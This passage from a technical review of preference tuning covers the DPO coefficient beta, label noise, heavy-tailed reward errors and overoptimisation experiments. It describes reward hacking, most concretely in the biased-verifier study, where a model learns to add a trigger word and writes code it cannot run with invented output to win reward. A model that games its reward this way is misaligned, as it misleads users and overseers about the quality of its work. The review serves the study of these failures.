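| 1 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 46 | Almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 220 | Almost 100% |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0 | 50% |

So lowering β increases the final margin over most of this range, but lowering it too far leaves the model where it started.

Kruzhilov found the same pattern when tuning a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference pairs. All runs used the same learning rate and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each update is proportional to the gradient. The first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of β. The final divergence was highest, at 0.83 nats per token, for the intermediate value β = 0.002. It was 0.54 at β = 0.01, and very small values of β barely changed the model.

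These are large movements. At 0.83 nats per token, an answer diverges more in eight tokens than best-of-1,000 sampling does over a whole answer (6 nats), although the same divergence can change quality by different amounts under different methods. Kruzhilov estimated the threshold, about 0.0006, from the same runs, so the results support the shape of the curve but don't independently test where it peaks.

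Developers usually train language models with AdamW instead of plain SGD, and AdamW offsets much of this effect. It divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. If β makes every gradient ten times smaller, the estimate also becomes ten times smaller, and the two changes cancel. Kruzhilov calculates that this cancellation works well for β between 0.01 and 0.2, the usual range for DPO.

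The cancellation fails only when β is so small that the gradients are comparable to the tiny constant AdamW adds to avoid dividing by zero. In Kruzhilov's runs, this happened at the start of training when β was about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. With AdamW on UltraFeedback, a model tuned at β = 0.001 clearly learned, while models tuned at β = 10⁻⁶ or below stayed close to the starting model.

Because AdamW rescales the remaining gradient, it can also partly offset fading that affects all pairs equally. It doesn't remove differences between pairs in the same batch.

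### Why researchers disagree about high and low β

Wu and colleagues write that a low β produces aggressive updates and a high β conservative ones. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite, with a larger β enforcing stronger updates and a smaller one keeping the model closer to the reference. Each description is correct under some conditions.

A low β moves the model further if training nearly reaches the point where opposing labels balance, as in the example with many annotators. It also tends to move the model further if developers adjust the learning rate for each β, or use AdamW with one β for the whole run, because β then has much less effect on the size of the early updates. These conditions are common, so Wu and colleagues' description is usually the better guide for choosing a single β.

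A high β moves the model further at the start of training with plain SGD, and in short runs that stop before the pushes fade. The strength of a pair's push is βσ(−βm), where m is the margin. A small increase in β therefore strengthens the push while βm is below about 1.28 and weakens it above that. At this threshold, the model's implied probability that the label is right is 78%. With β = 0.1, the threshold is a margin of 12.8.

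The description by He and colleagues also fits their own method, which uses a different β for each pair. Language models rate how large the difference between the two answers is and how confident they are that the label is justified. Pairs with higher ratings get a higher β, between 0.03 and 0.3. AdamW rescales the combined gradient of all the pairs, so it can't cancel these differences. At the first update, a pair with β = 0.3 pushes its margin ten times as hard as a pair with β = 0.03. Its push stays stronger until both margins reach about 10.4, after which the pair with the lower β pushes harder.

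He and colleagues want clear, reliable pairs to influence the model more, and a higher β achieves this early in training. If training continued until opposing labels balanced, those pairs would end with smaller margins than at a lower β. Giving reliable pairs more weight in the loss would avoid this reversal, but He and colleagues prove that fixed weights can't reproduce the effect of different βs, because the weights would have to change as the margins grew.

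Wu and colleagues also raise β when the gap between the chosen and rejected answers is large, but they aim to make the updates more cautious. They set β separately for each batch and measure the gap by the model's own average βm, using a baseline β. Since β changes from one batch to the next, AdamW's running estimate doesn't fully cancel it. Raising β should therefore make updates more cautious only once βm is above roughly 1.28, and stronger earlier in training.

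The effect of β on noisy labels also differs between the first update and a long run. Zhao warns that a large β can make updates more sensitive to noise, while Wu and colleagues raise β to avoid overfitting to it. At the first update, a mistaken label pushes the model the wrong way with strength β/2, so a higher β does more damage. Over a long run, a low β lets the same mistake push the margin much further before the effect fades.

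Some of the confusion about β is only notation. Azar and colleagues write τ for the coefficient that most papers call β. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) multiplies the KL penalty by 1/β, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), Yuan, Yu and colleagues define β as one divided by the penalty coefficient, but their formula for the optimal model divides the reward by β, which is correct only if β is the coefficient itself.

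The training loss also doesn't show which of two runs has moved further, because it depends only on the product βm. If two runs have the same loss on a pair and one has half the β, its margin is twice as large. Kruzhilov tuned the Qwen model on UltraFeedback with SGD at β = 0.01 and β = 0.02, and doubled the learning rate for the lower β. The validation losses were almost identical, but the KL divergences differed by a factor of about three. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers, differed by about 14 percentage points. In a similar comparison on HelpSteer3, the divergences differed tenfold.

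## When label errors only slow improvement and when they reverse it

Moving a model a long way on noisy labels sounds dangerous. The argument for the danger has three premises:

1. Wrong labels put errors into the learned score, so some answers score higher than they deserve and others lower.
2. Tuning shifts the model towards high-scoring answers, and these tend to be answers whose errors are favourable.
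3. Beyond some point, this selection makes the model's answers worse.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but they don't imply that answers get worse. Suppose a score is the sum of true reward and error, which vary independently in bell curves of the same width centered on zero. An answer that scores 4 then has a true reward of 2 on average, and the other 2 is error. An answer that scores 6 has an average true reward of 3. Higher scores overstate quality by more, but the answer with the higher score is still better on average, so quality falls only if something else goes wrong.

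### Errors that never reverse the improvement

Suppose the true reward of the starting model's answers to a prompt is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance s², and the learned score is the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance e². The optimal model reweights each answer by exp(score/β), which equals exp(true reward/β) times exp(error/β). Because true reward and error are independent, the first factor changes only the distribution of true reward, and the second changes only the distribution of error.

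Multiplying a normal density by exp(v/β) moves its mean up by the variance divided by β and leaves its width alone. Average true reward therefore rises by s²/β and average error by e²/β. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by m costs m² divided by twice the variance, in nats, so the two shifts together cost

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2} + \frac{e^2}{2\beta^2} = \frac{s^2+e^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad \text{gain in true reward} = \frac{s^2}{\beta} = s^2\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}}{s^2+e^2}}$$

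When s = 1, one nat of divergence raises true reward by 1.41 units if there is no error and by 1.00 if e = 1. The table gives results for larger divergences and larger errors.

| KL divergence | True reward, no error | True reward, e = 1 | Learned score, e = 1 | True reward, e = 3 | Learned score, e = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1.41 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.45 | 4.47 |
| 4 nats | 2.83 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.89 | 8.94 |
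| 9 nats | 4.24 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.34 | 13.42 |

At e = 3 the learned score overstates the improvement tenfold, but true reward still never falls. The errors only slow improvement, because the model has to move twice as many nats to reach a given true reward when e = 1, and ten times as many when e = 3.

At a fixed β, the gain is s²/β regardless of the error. Random label flips are a little worse because they also shrink the gaps between scores. If the score contains only a fraction a of the true reward, the gain is a·s²/β, which is smaller but still positive.

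A more general rule explains why nothing reverses here. For any score and any distribution of answers, lowering β changes average true reward at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\text{true reward}]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(\text{true reward},\ \text{score})$$

where the covariance is over the answers that the optimal model gives at that β. So quality keeps rising as long as, among those answers, the ones with higher scores tend to be better. In the normal example the covariance stays at s² (or as²) however far tuning goes. A reversal requires it to turn negative at some point.

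The normal distribution isn't essential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the optimal model's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero if true reward has no upper limit, true reward and error are independent, and neither has heavy tails. The result depends on both independence and light tails.

### Random flips and the 50% threshold

The clearest experimental test of slowed against reversed learning comes from reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program that marks each answer right or wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied what happens when the verifier makes random mistakes. They summarise its quality with Youden's index:

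$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right answer}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong answer})$$

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that guesses by coin toss has J = 0. If the verifier errs at the same rate ε on right and wrong answers, J equals 1 − 2ε. Randomly flipping preference labels at rate ε multiplies a preference's distance from 50% by the same factor.

Their analysis covers GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their simplified model, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero when J is positive, stays constant when J is zero and grows towards one when J is negative. Noise that leaves J positive only slows the improvement. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

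To test this, they trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verifier's verdicts at random. The starting model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs, the results were:

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
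| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. Training with a verifier that rejected 70% of right answers still improved the model, while training with one slightly worse than a coin toss nearly destroyed its performance. Part of that drop may have come from Rad and colleagues' software, which added wrong rejections by giving zero reward to answers that ran past the length limit. The claim that noise changes only the speed of learning has weaker support, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped and nobody knows whether they would have caught up.

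These runs also had no KL penalty. With one, training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back to the starting model, and noise weakens only the reward's pull. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that when the penalty's weight β is fixed, random flips lower the final accuracy however long training lasts, although accuracy stays above the starting model's.

A positive J doesn't guarantee improvement in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In the same study, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test with 40% of rewards flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. Real verifier errors aren't random, but *When the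 Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that training on naturally incomplete test suites, which still separated right answers from wrong ones on average, didn't make wrong answers more common.

For preference labels, the closest counterpart is a theorem about DPO and related losses. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, bound how often a tuned model ranks a new pair the wrong way, which they define as a margin of zero or less. The proof makes these assumptions:

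- Flips are random and have the same probability ε on every pair.
- The model's internal representations of the prompts form two tight clusters that point in sufficiently different directions. One answer is right for one cluster and the opposite answer for the other.
- Training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

Under these conditions, with high probability, the ranking error stays below a constant times exp(−dγ²/(5(2+γ))), provided that

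$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

Here N is the number of pairs, d is the number of dimensions in the representation and γ measures how tight the clusters are. For d = 4,096, as in the Llama models, and leaving out the constant, the bound is about 2% at γ = 0.1 and effectively zero at γ = 1. The tolerable noise rate approaches one half as the dataset grows, but the number of labels required grows at least in proportion to 1/(1−2ε)², where ε is the noise rate. Going from 10% to 40% noise multiplies that factor by 16.

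Im and Li then tuned Llama models on yes-or-no questions about a persona's behaviour, raising the share of flipped labels from 0 to 50%. Test accuracy stayed high at higher noise rates for a behaviour whose positive and negative examples the model represented very differently. For a behaviour whose examples were less separated, accuracy began to drop at lower noise rates and fell almost in a straight line towards 50%. An instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters separated the examples better than a model with 3 billion, and its accuracy held up under more noise.

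This is good evidence that random label flips alone needn't ruin gentle tuning, but weak evidence about strong tuning, because the theorem applies only to runs that stop early. The theorem also covers only ranking, not how often the model gives the better answer.

Disagreement among annotators suggests error rates of roughly 10–30%, well below one half, so random errors alone should rarely reverse improvement. Errors that concentrate on particular answers are more dangerous.

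### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, so extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. If a reward model's errors have a heavy tail, a few answers will have extremely high scores unrelated to their quality.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the learned score has a heavy upper tail under the starting model, a model can exceed any target average score with arbitrarily little divergence from the starting model. If true reward has a light tail, such a small divergence can hardly change its average. A model can therefore have an enormous average score with almost no divergence and no real improvement. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

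A numerical example shows why the KL penalty fails. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. Tuning the model to give such answers 1% of the time adds at least 10 points to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats because 99% of the model's behaviour stays the same. If the model is instead tuned to give one answer in 10,000 an error above 100,000, the average score still rises by at least 10 points, and the divergence falls to about 0.0024 nats. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, making errors above 1,000 appear 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

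With a heavy tail, the KL-regularised objective has no maximum at any β, because some change to the model can always raise the score by more than it raises the penalty. The normalising constant Z(x) in the formula for the optimal model is infinite.

Best-of-n sampling has the same problem. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for keeping only answers that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average true reward back to where it started. Answers that pass a very high threshold nearly always do so because of a huge error in their score, and their quality hardly matters.

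These theorems prove that bad models with high scores exist, but not that training reaches them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training raises the reward and the divergence together. A language model with a length limit has a finite number of possible answers, so its scores can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but rare answers could still score high enough to cause the same trouble.

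They looked for such answers in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Because sampling seldom finds the most extreme cases, they also searched for inputs that would maximise Starling's score. If the chat model produced the best input they found in 1% of its answers, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 and its divergence would be 13.35 nats, which is a very small gain for so much divergence.

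Both models therefore look light-tailed, though two models are a small sample and a limited search can miss extreme inputs. Developers can also rule out the problem by capping the reward. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that gold reward fell under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those reward models depended on answer quality, although they can't exclude heavier tails.

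### Answers that the labels barely cover

Errors depend on quality if a score is accurate for some kinds of answer and erratic for others. This could easily happen with a reward model whose training pairs contain many sensible answers and few strange ones.

Suppose true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learned score is exactly right except for poor answers, those with a true reward between −2 and −1. For these, the score has a normal error with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2. About 14% of the starting model's answers fall into this group. The errors have a light tail and average out to zero at every level of quality. The optimal models for this score are:

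| β | KL divergence | Average learned score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 nats | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 nats | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.65 nats | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.67 | 2.4 nats | 2.64 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 nats | 5.78 | −0.60 |

At first, tuning mostly selects good answers. But the errors vary more widely than true quality, so the highest scores go to poor answers that errors happen to overrate. Once β is low enough for those scores to dominate, the model becomes worse than before tuning, even as its learned score keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues give a related example in which only answers of middling quality have erratic scores.

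DPO can go wrong with even less noise than this. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proves two results about a three-armed bandit, a problem with one prompt and three possible answers. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no answer can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely as another, so the model can't move far from its starting point.

Their first proposition concerns a bad answer that looks good by chance. In one version, answers A and B have a true reward of 1 and C has a true reward of 0. The starting model gives A and B 42% of the time each and C 16%, which is the best it can do within the limit. The dataset has N comparisons, each of which is between A and C with probability 1/N and otherwise between A and B. The failure then takes three steps:

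1. The chance that C appears in exactly one comparison is at least 1/e, or 37%, for any N of 2 or more.
2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator prefers C to A 27% of the time, because the gap in reward is only 1. Both events therefore happen with a probability of at least 9.9%.
3. When they do, the only label about C favours it, so DPO raises C to its limit.

The tuned model gives each answer a third of the time, and its average true reward drops from 0.84 to 0.67. The value of β makes no difference, as with any single label. The proof even assumes that DPO already has the right weights for A and B.

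In another version, B is also worthless and the starting model gives all three answers equally often. The same unlucky label leaves the tuned model with an average reward of 0.42. The starting model gets 0.33 and the best model within the limit would get 0.58, so the error only reduces the improvement. The proposition also covers several other losses, including IPO.

The second proposition concerns a good answer that looks bad by chance. If training starts from the best model within the limit, then with a probability of at least 9.9%, DPO at any β lowers average true reward by more than 0.1. For example, suppose that C has a reward of 1, A and B have a reward of 0, and the starting model gives C 58% of the time. The data contain one comparison with C, which C loses. If training then pushes C's weight down to its limit and leaves the weights of A and B unchanged, C's share falls to 33% and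 average reward falls from 0.58 to 0.33.

That change has a divergence of only about 0.12 nats, and the drop from 0.84 to 0.67 in the first proposition's example has a divergence of about 0.10 nats. Staying close to the reference model therefore doesn't protect a good starting model. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but even a small move can do this damage if it is towards an answer about which the data contain almost no evidence.

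In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) express the same problem in terms of guarantees. DPO's guarantees require data that cover the answers of every model that training might produce. For methods that lower their estimates where data are scarce, the data need to cover only the answers of a good model. In their simplest case, two answers have almost equal estimated rewards, but the slightly higher estimate is much less certain. DPO favors the answer with the less certain estimate, while a cautious method favors the other.

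The bandit results describe a worst case. The construction makes C rarer as the dataset grows, so the expected number of comparisons with C stays at one. If C kept a fixed share of the comparisons, more data would solve the problem. Unlike a bandit, a language model also learns about C from labels on similar answers to other prompts, and those labels may outweigh a single bad one.

Label noise makes the unlucky event more common. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the chance that the lone label favours C in the first example rises from 27% to 36%, and the lower bound on the probability of failure rises from 9.9% to about 13%. But the failure also happens without any flips, because even a careful annotator's choices vary. Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy, POWER-DL, changes both the objective and the labels.

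### Errors that all labels share

A bias common to all annotators can reverse improvement even when every answer has plenty of labels. Suppose annotators like longer answers and overlook the cost of padding. Let L be how much longer an answer is than usual, with a standard normal distribution across the starting model's answers, and let q be the rest of its quality, which is independent of L and has variance s². The true reward is q − kL²/2, so unusual lengths do harm, but the labels teach the score q + bL. Lowering β then moves the average of q up by s²/β and the average length up by b/β, which changes average true reward by

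$$\frac{s^2}{\beta} - \frac{k\,b^2}{2\beta^2}$$

With s = b = 1 and k = 0.5, true reward is 0.75 above its starting value at β = 1 and peaks at 1.0 above it at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25 the gain is zero, and at any lower β the model is worse than before tuning. The learned score keeps rising as β falls. Adding independent random errors to the score wouldn't move the peak in true reward, so the best β can't be determined from the noise rate alone.

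Experiments with biased verifiers have had equally varied outcomes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on sums of long decimal numbers, where they could calculate the right answer and insert errors of their choice. With a correct verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result, even when the verifier rejected half of the right answers.

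They then made the verifier accept any answer that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, a model that scored 85.6% with a correct verifier stopped improving at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model added a polite opening and otherwise reasoned much as before, but it had nothing more to learn once every answer earned full reward. With "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and invented the output.

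Egashira and colleagues tested many three-token phrases in place of single words to see which did damage. The result depended mainly on how often the starting model used the phrase and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Among phrases associated with wrong answers, common ones caused a collapse and rare ones mostly disappeared during training. Phrases associated with right answers tended to produce a plateau.

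The initial error rate predicted none of this. In one test, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one on either side, and the models stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the researchers halved the accepted range by limiting it to one side, the verifier made strictly fewer mistakes, yet the models did worse. Youden's index is also unreliable as an early warning, because the share of wrong answers that a biased verifier accepts can rise from very low to nearly 100% as the model learns what earns a reward.

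The errors in Egashira and colleagues' experiments are in a program's verdicts on tasks with one right answer, and a bias in preference labels may act differently. In DPO, the model can't keep generating new answers that exploit the bias, but reinforcement learning against a reward model lets it do so at every step, which is much closer to those experiments.

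## Experiments on pushing models too far against imperfect preferences

To find the point where more tuning does harm, researchers have to tune past it and measure quality along the way, usually with a gold reward model or a language-model judge.

### Following a reward model too far

Gao and colleagues ran their gold-reward experiments in 2022 on GPT-3 models that are long out of date, but later researchers still use the experiments' design and formulas. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters answered InstructGPT prompts, and small reward models trained on 90,000 gold labels scored the answers. The team optimised against those scores with best-of-n sampling, for n up to 60,000, or with PPO. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting model averaged zero.

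With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

A larger a makes the score rise faster, and a larger b makes it start falling sooner. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and change with the reward model's size and data. The paper writes them as α and β, but this β is unrelated to the β in DPO.

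Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · exp(a/b − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | About 7.4 times the peak's |

One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. In an example with invented numbers, best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25 peaks at a gold score of 1.0 after 4 nats and returns to zero at 16 nats, while reinforcement learning with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 peaks at 0.90 after 20 nats and returns to zero at about 148.

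Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several, so a good fit alone would prove little. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small amounts of tuning, because its slope at zero is infinite.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to one small reward model was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which the small model scored far higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

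Larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, a stayed almost the same across reward models of different sizes, while b fell as they grew. Small changes in b have a large effect because b appears inside an exponential. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.55.

Using four times as many comparisons also raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change it. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, started with better answers and gained less from tuning, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

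The experiments with a KL penalty are the most relevant to choosing β. The penalty made the model settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping training early would have. At any given divergence, runs with a penalty got higher scores from the small reward model than runs without one, but their gold scores were no better. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their other training settings.

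Divergence in nats also isn't comparable between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and far more before the score fell, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

All the labels in these experiments agreed with the gold reward, so overoptimisation doesn't require label noise. Since independent, normally distributed errors would only slow the improvement, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If they are right, collecting new labels as the model changes should help. Their formula for reinforcement learning predicts that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds b·d·log k to the gold score. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the score peaks at 0.90 in a single round, and four rounds covering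 the same distance would raise it to about 2.1. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

Aouad and colleagues recently re-examined the effect of dataset size, for which Gao and colleagues had found no simple formula. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192. This peak score rose linearly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root grows by only about 40% from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, so the returns from extra labels diminish quickly.

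In Aouad and colleagues' version with randomly drawn labels, 33.6% contradicted the gold reward. The same formula still explained about 95% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99% for correct labels. The fit describes how the peaks grow with data but doesn't measure how much the noise lowers them. A plain logarithm fits about as well. They also picked the best n using the gold score, which developers can't do, and they didn't train a language model on the rewards.

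### Adding label noise

Coste and colleagues tested noise and strong optimisation together. They rebuilt Gao and colleagues' design with open models: a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold reward model with 7 billion. The gold model labelled the better of two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. The team trained reward models on these labels and on a copy with 25% of them wrong.

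One study used best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With correct labels, overoptimisation was hard to observe in this range. With 25% of labels wrong, the gold score rose to a clear peak and then fell. The noise therefore did more than slow the improvement, even at a rate well below 50%.

This doesn't contradict the theory of random flips, which assumes enough labels for the flips to average out. Here each pair had only one label and the reward models went over the data five times, so they could partly memorise individual mistakes. Some answers would then score too high because of quirks in one training run. The paper doesn't test this explanation directly, but one measurement supports it. When the team trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, the models' scores for the language model's answers differed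 much more if the labels were noisy.

Coste and colleagues used that disagreement to reduce the damage. They combined the five reward models, which together are called an ensemble, in three ways: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or taking the average and subtracting a multiple of the variance. Suppose that four of the five give answer A a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give answer B a score of 1.8:

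| | Average | Lowest score | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer B | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Averaging still picks A because of one reward model's mistake, while the two cautious rules pick B.

The experiments followed the same pattern. With noisy labels and best-of-n, the averaged score still led to overoptimisation, but neither cautious rule did within the range tested. At the largest n, ensembles beat the average single reward model's gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. (The paper's abstract puts the maximum at 70%.)

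These percentages overstate the benefit under noise for a typical prompt. In prompt-by-prompt comparisons, the ensemble that subtracted the variance beat single reward models 57% of the time with correct labels and 58% with noisy ones. Part of the difference between 30% and 75% may reflect a lower baseline, since noise had reduced the single models' scores.

With PPO and noisy labels, the team could prevent overoptimisation with a single reward model only by raising the KL penalty's coefficient to 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably. With either cautious ensemble, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the gold reward. The gold score then stayed stable when they extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, and the ensembles still helped with 35% label noise.

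A KL penalty lowers the reward for every departure from the starting model, including the useful ones. A cautious ensemble lowers it only where its members disagree, so the language model can still move towards answers that all of them score highly. This probably explains why the combination did better than a strong penalty.

The same reasoning suggests that ensembles will fail when annotators share a bias. The five reward models learned from the same labels and differed only in their random seeds. If annotators had all favoured long answers, all five models would probably have rated long answers higher, and there would have been no disagreement to penalise. Coste and colleagues tested only random label flips, on small models.

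Validation loss wouldn't necessarily have identified the reward models prone to overoptimisation. Among five models trained on correct labels, the one with the worst validation loss was the only one that didn't overoptimise.

### The same decline in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect it to be safer. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries.

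The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). SLiC stops increasing a pair's margin once β times the margin reaches 1. Each run lasted one epoch, with four intermediate checkpoints. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 prompts. A win rate measured on so few prompts has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single run's result.

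For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. In the low-β runs, which diverged most, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually did best after only a quarter of the epoch, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. Limiting training to a single epoch therefore isn't enough protection, because a model can be pushed too far before it has seen every label once.

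At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved further from the reference model than the larger ones did, and it started to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower than DPO did, and the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. This fits the argument that a finite target for each margin limits how far the model moves.

Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to the win rates. It described the rise and fall well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted about equally well, and this is essentially the best-of-n formula. The data show a peak but aren't enough to determine the exact shape of the curve.

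Quality can fall under DPO even though no reward model scores new answers. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities in each pair, so training can shift probability to answers outside the data. To test this, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small neural network on a single preference between two short sequences. With DPO, IPO and SLiC alike, the network gave substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the pair.

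During training, neither the loss nor the share of pairs the model ranked correctly tracked the win rate within a given model size. Adding a penalty for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline in win rate, so the models weren't only exploiting a preference for long summaries.

People labelled the data in this experiment, so some labels were presumably wrong, but the team didn't vary the noise rate. The results show that DPO can overoptimise on ordinary human data, but they don't show how much of the damage comes from label noise.

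Later experiments found the same decline in newer models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons. By the second epoch, the model's win rate against its own starting version was well below 50%, so tuning had made it worse. Barla and colleagues used DPO to train several models on UltraFeedback, and in every model the win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. With their ensemble version of DPO, the win rate levelled off instead, provided that the ensemble had at least two or three members, depending on the model.

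The peak came after a quarter of an epoch in one study and after a few epochs in another, so no standard number of passes is safe. Overoptimisation seems to be worst when regularisation is weak. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reweight the loss to account for the reference model's distribution, and they report that this helps most under weak regularisation.

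### When the lowest β gave the best result

A low β doesn't always lead to a decline, though. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied online DPO on creative writing. In online DPO, the current model keeps writing new pairs of answers and a judge labels them. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. Smaller judges trained on its labels supplied the preferences for tuning.

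In one set of runs, they varied β from 0.1 down to 0.002. They measured quality with Elo ratings, which turn the results of many pairwise comparisons into a score for each model. The highest gold rating rose from about 378 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002. A β of 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01, but stronger tuning (lower β) clearly helped overall.

These runs lasted only 260 steps, and performance might have started to fall in a longer run. Online DPO may also be able to train the model further before performance falls, because the judge labels the kinds of answers the model currently gives, even as the model changes.

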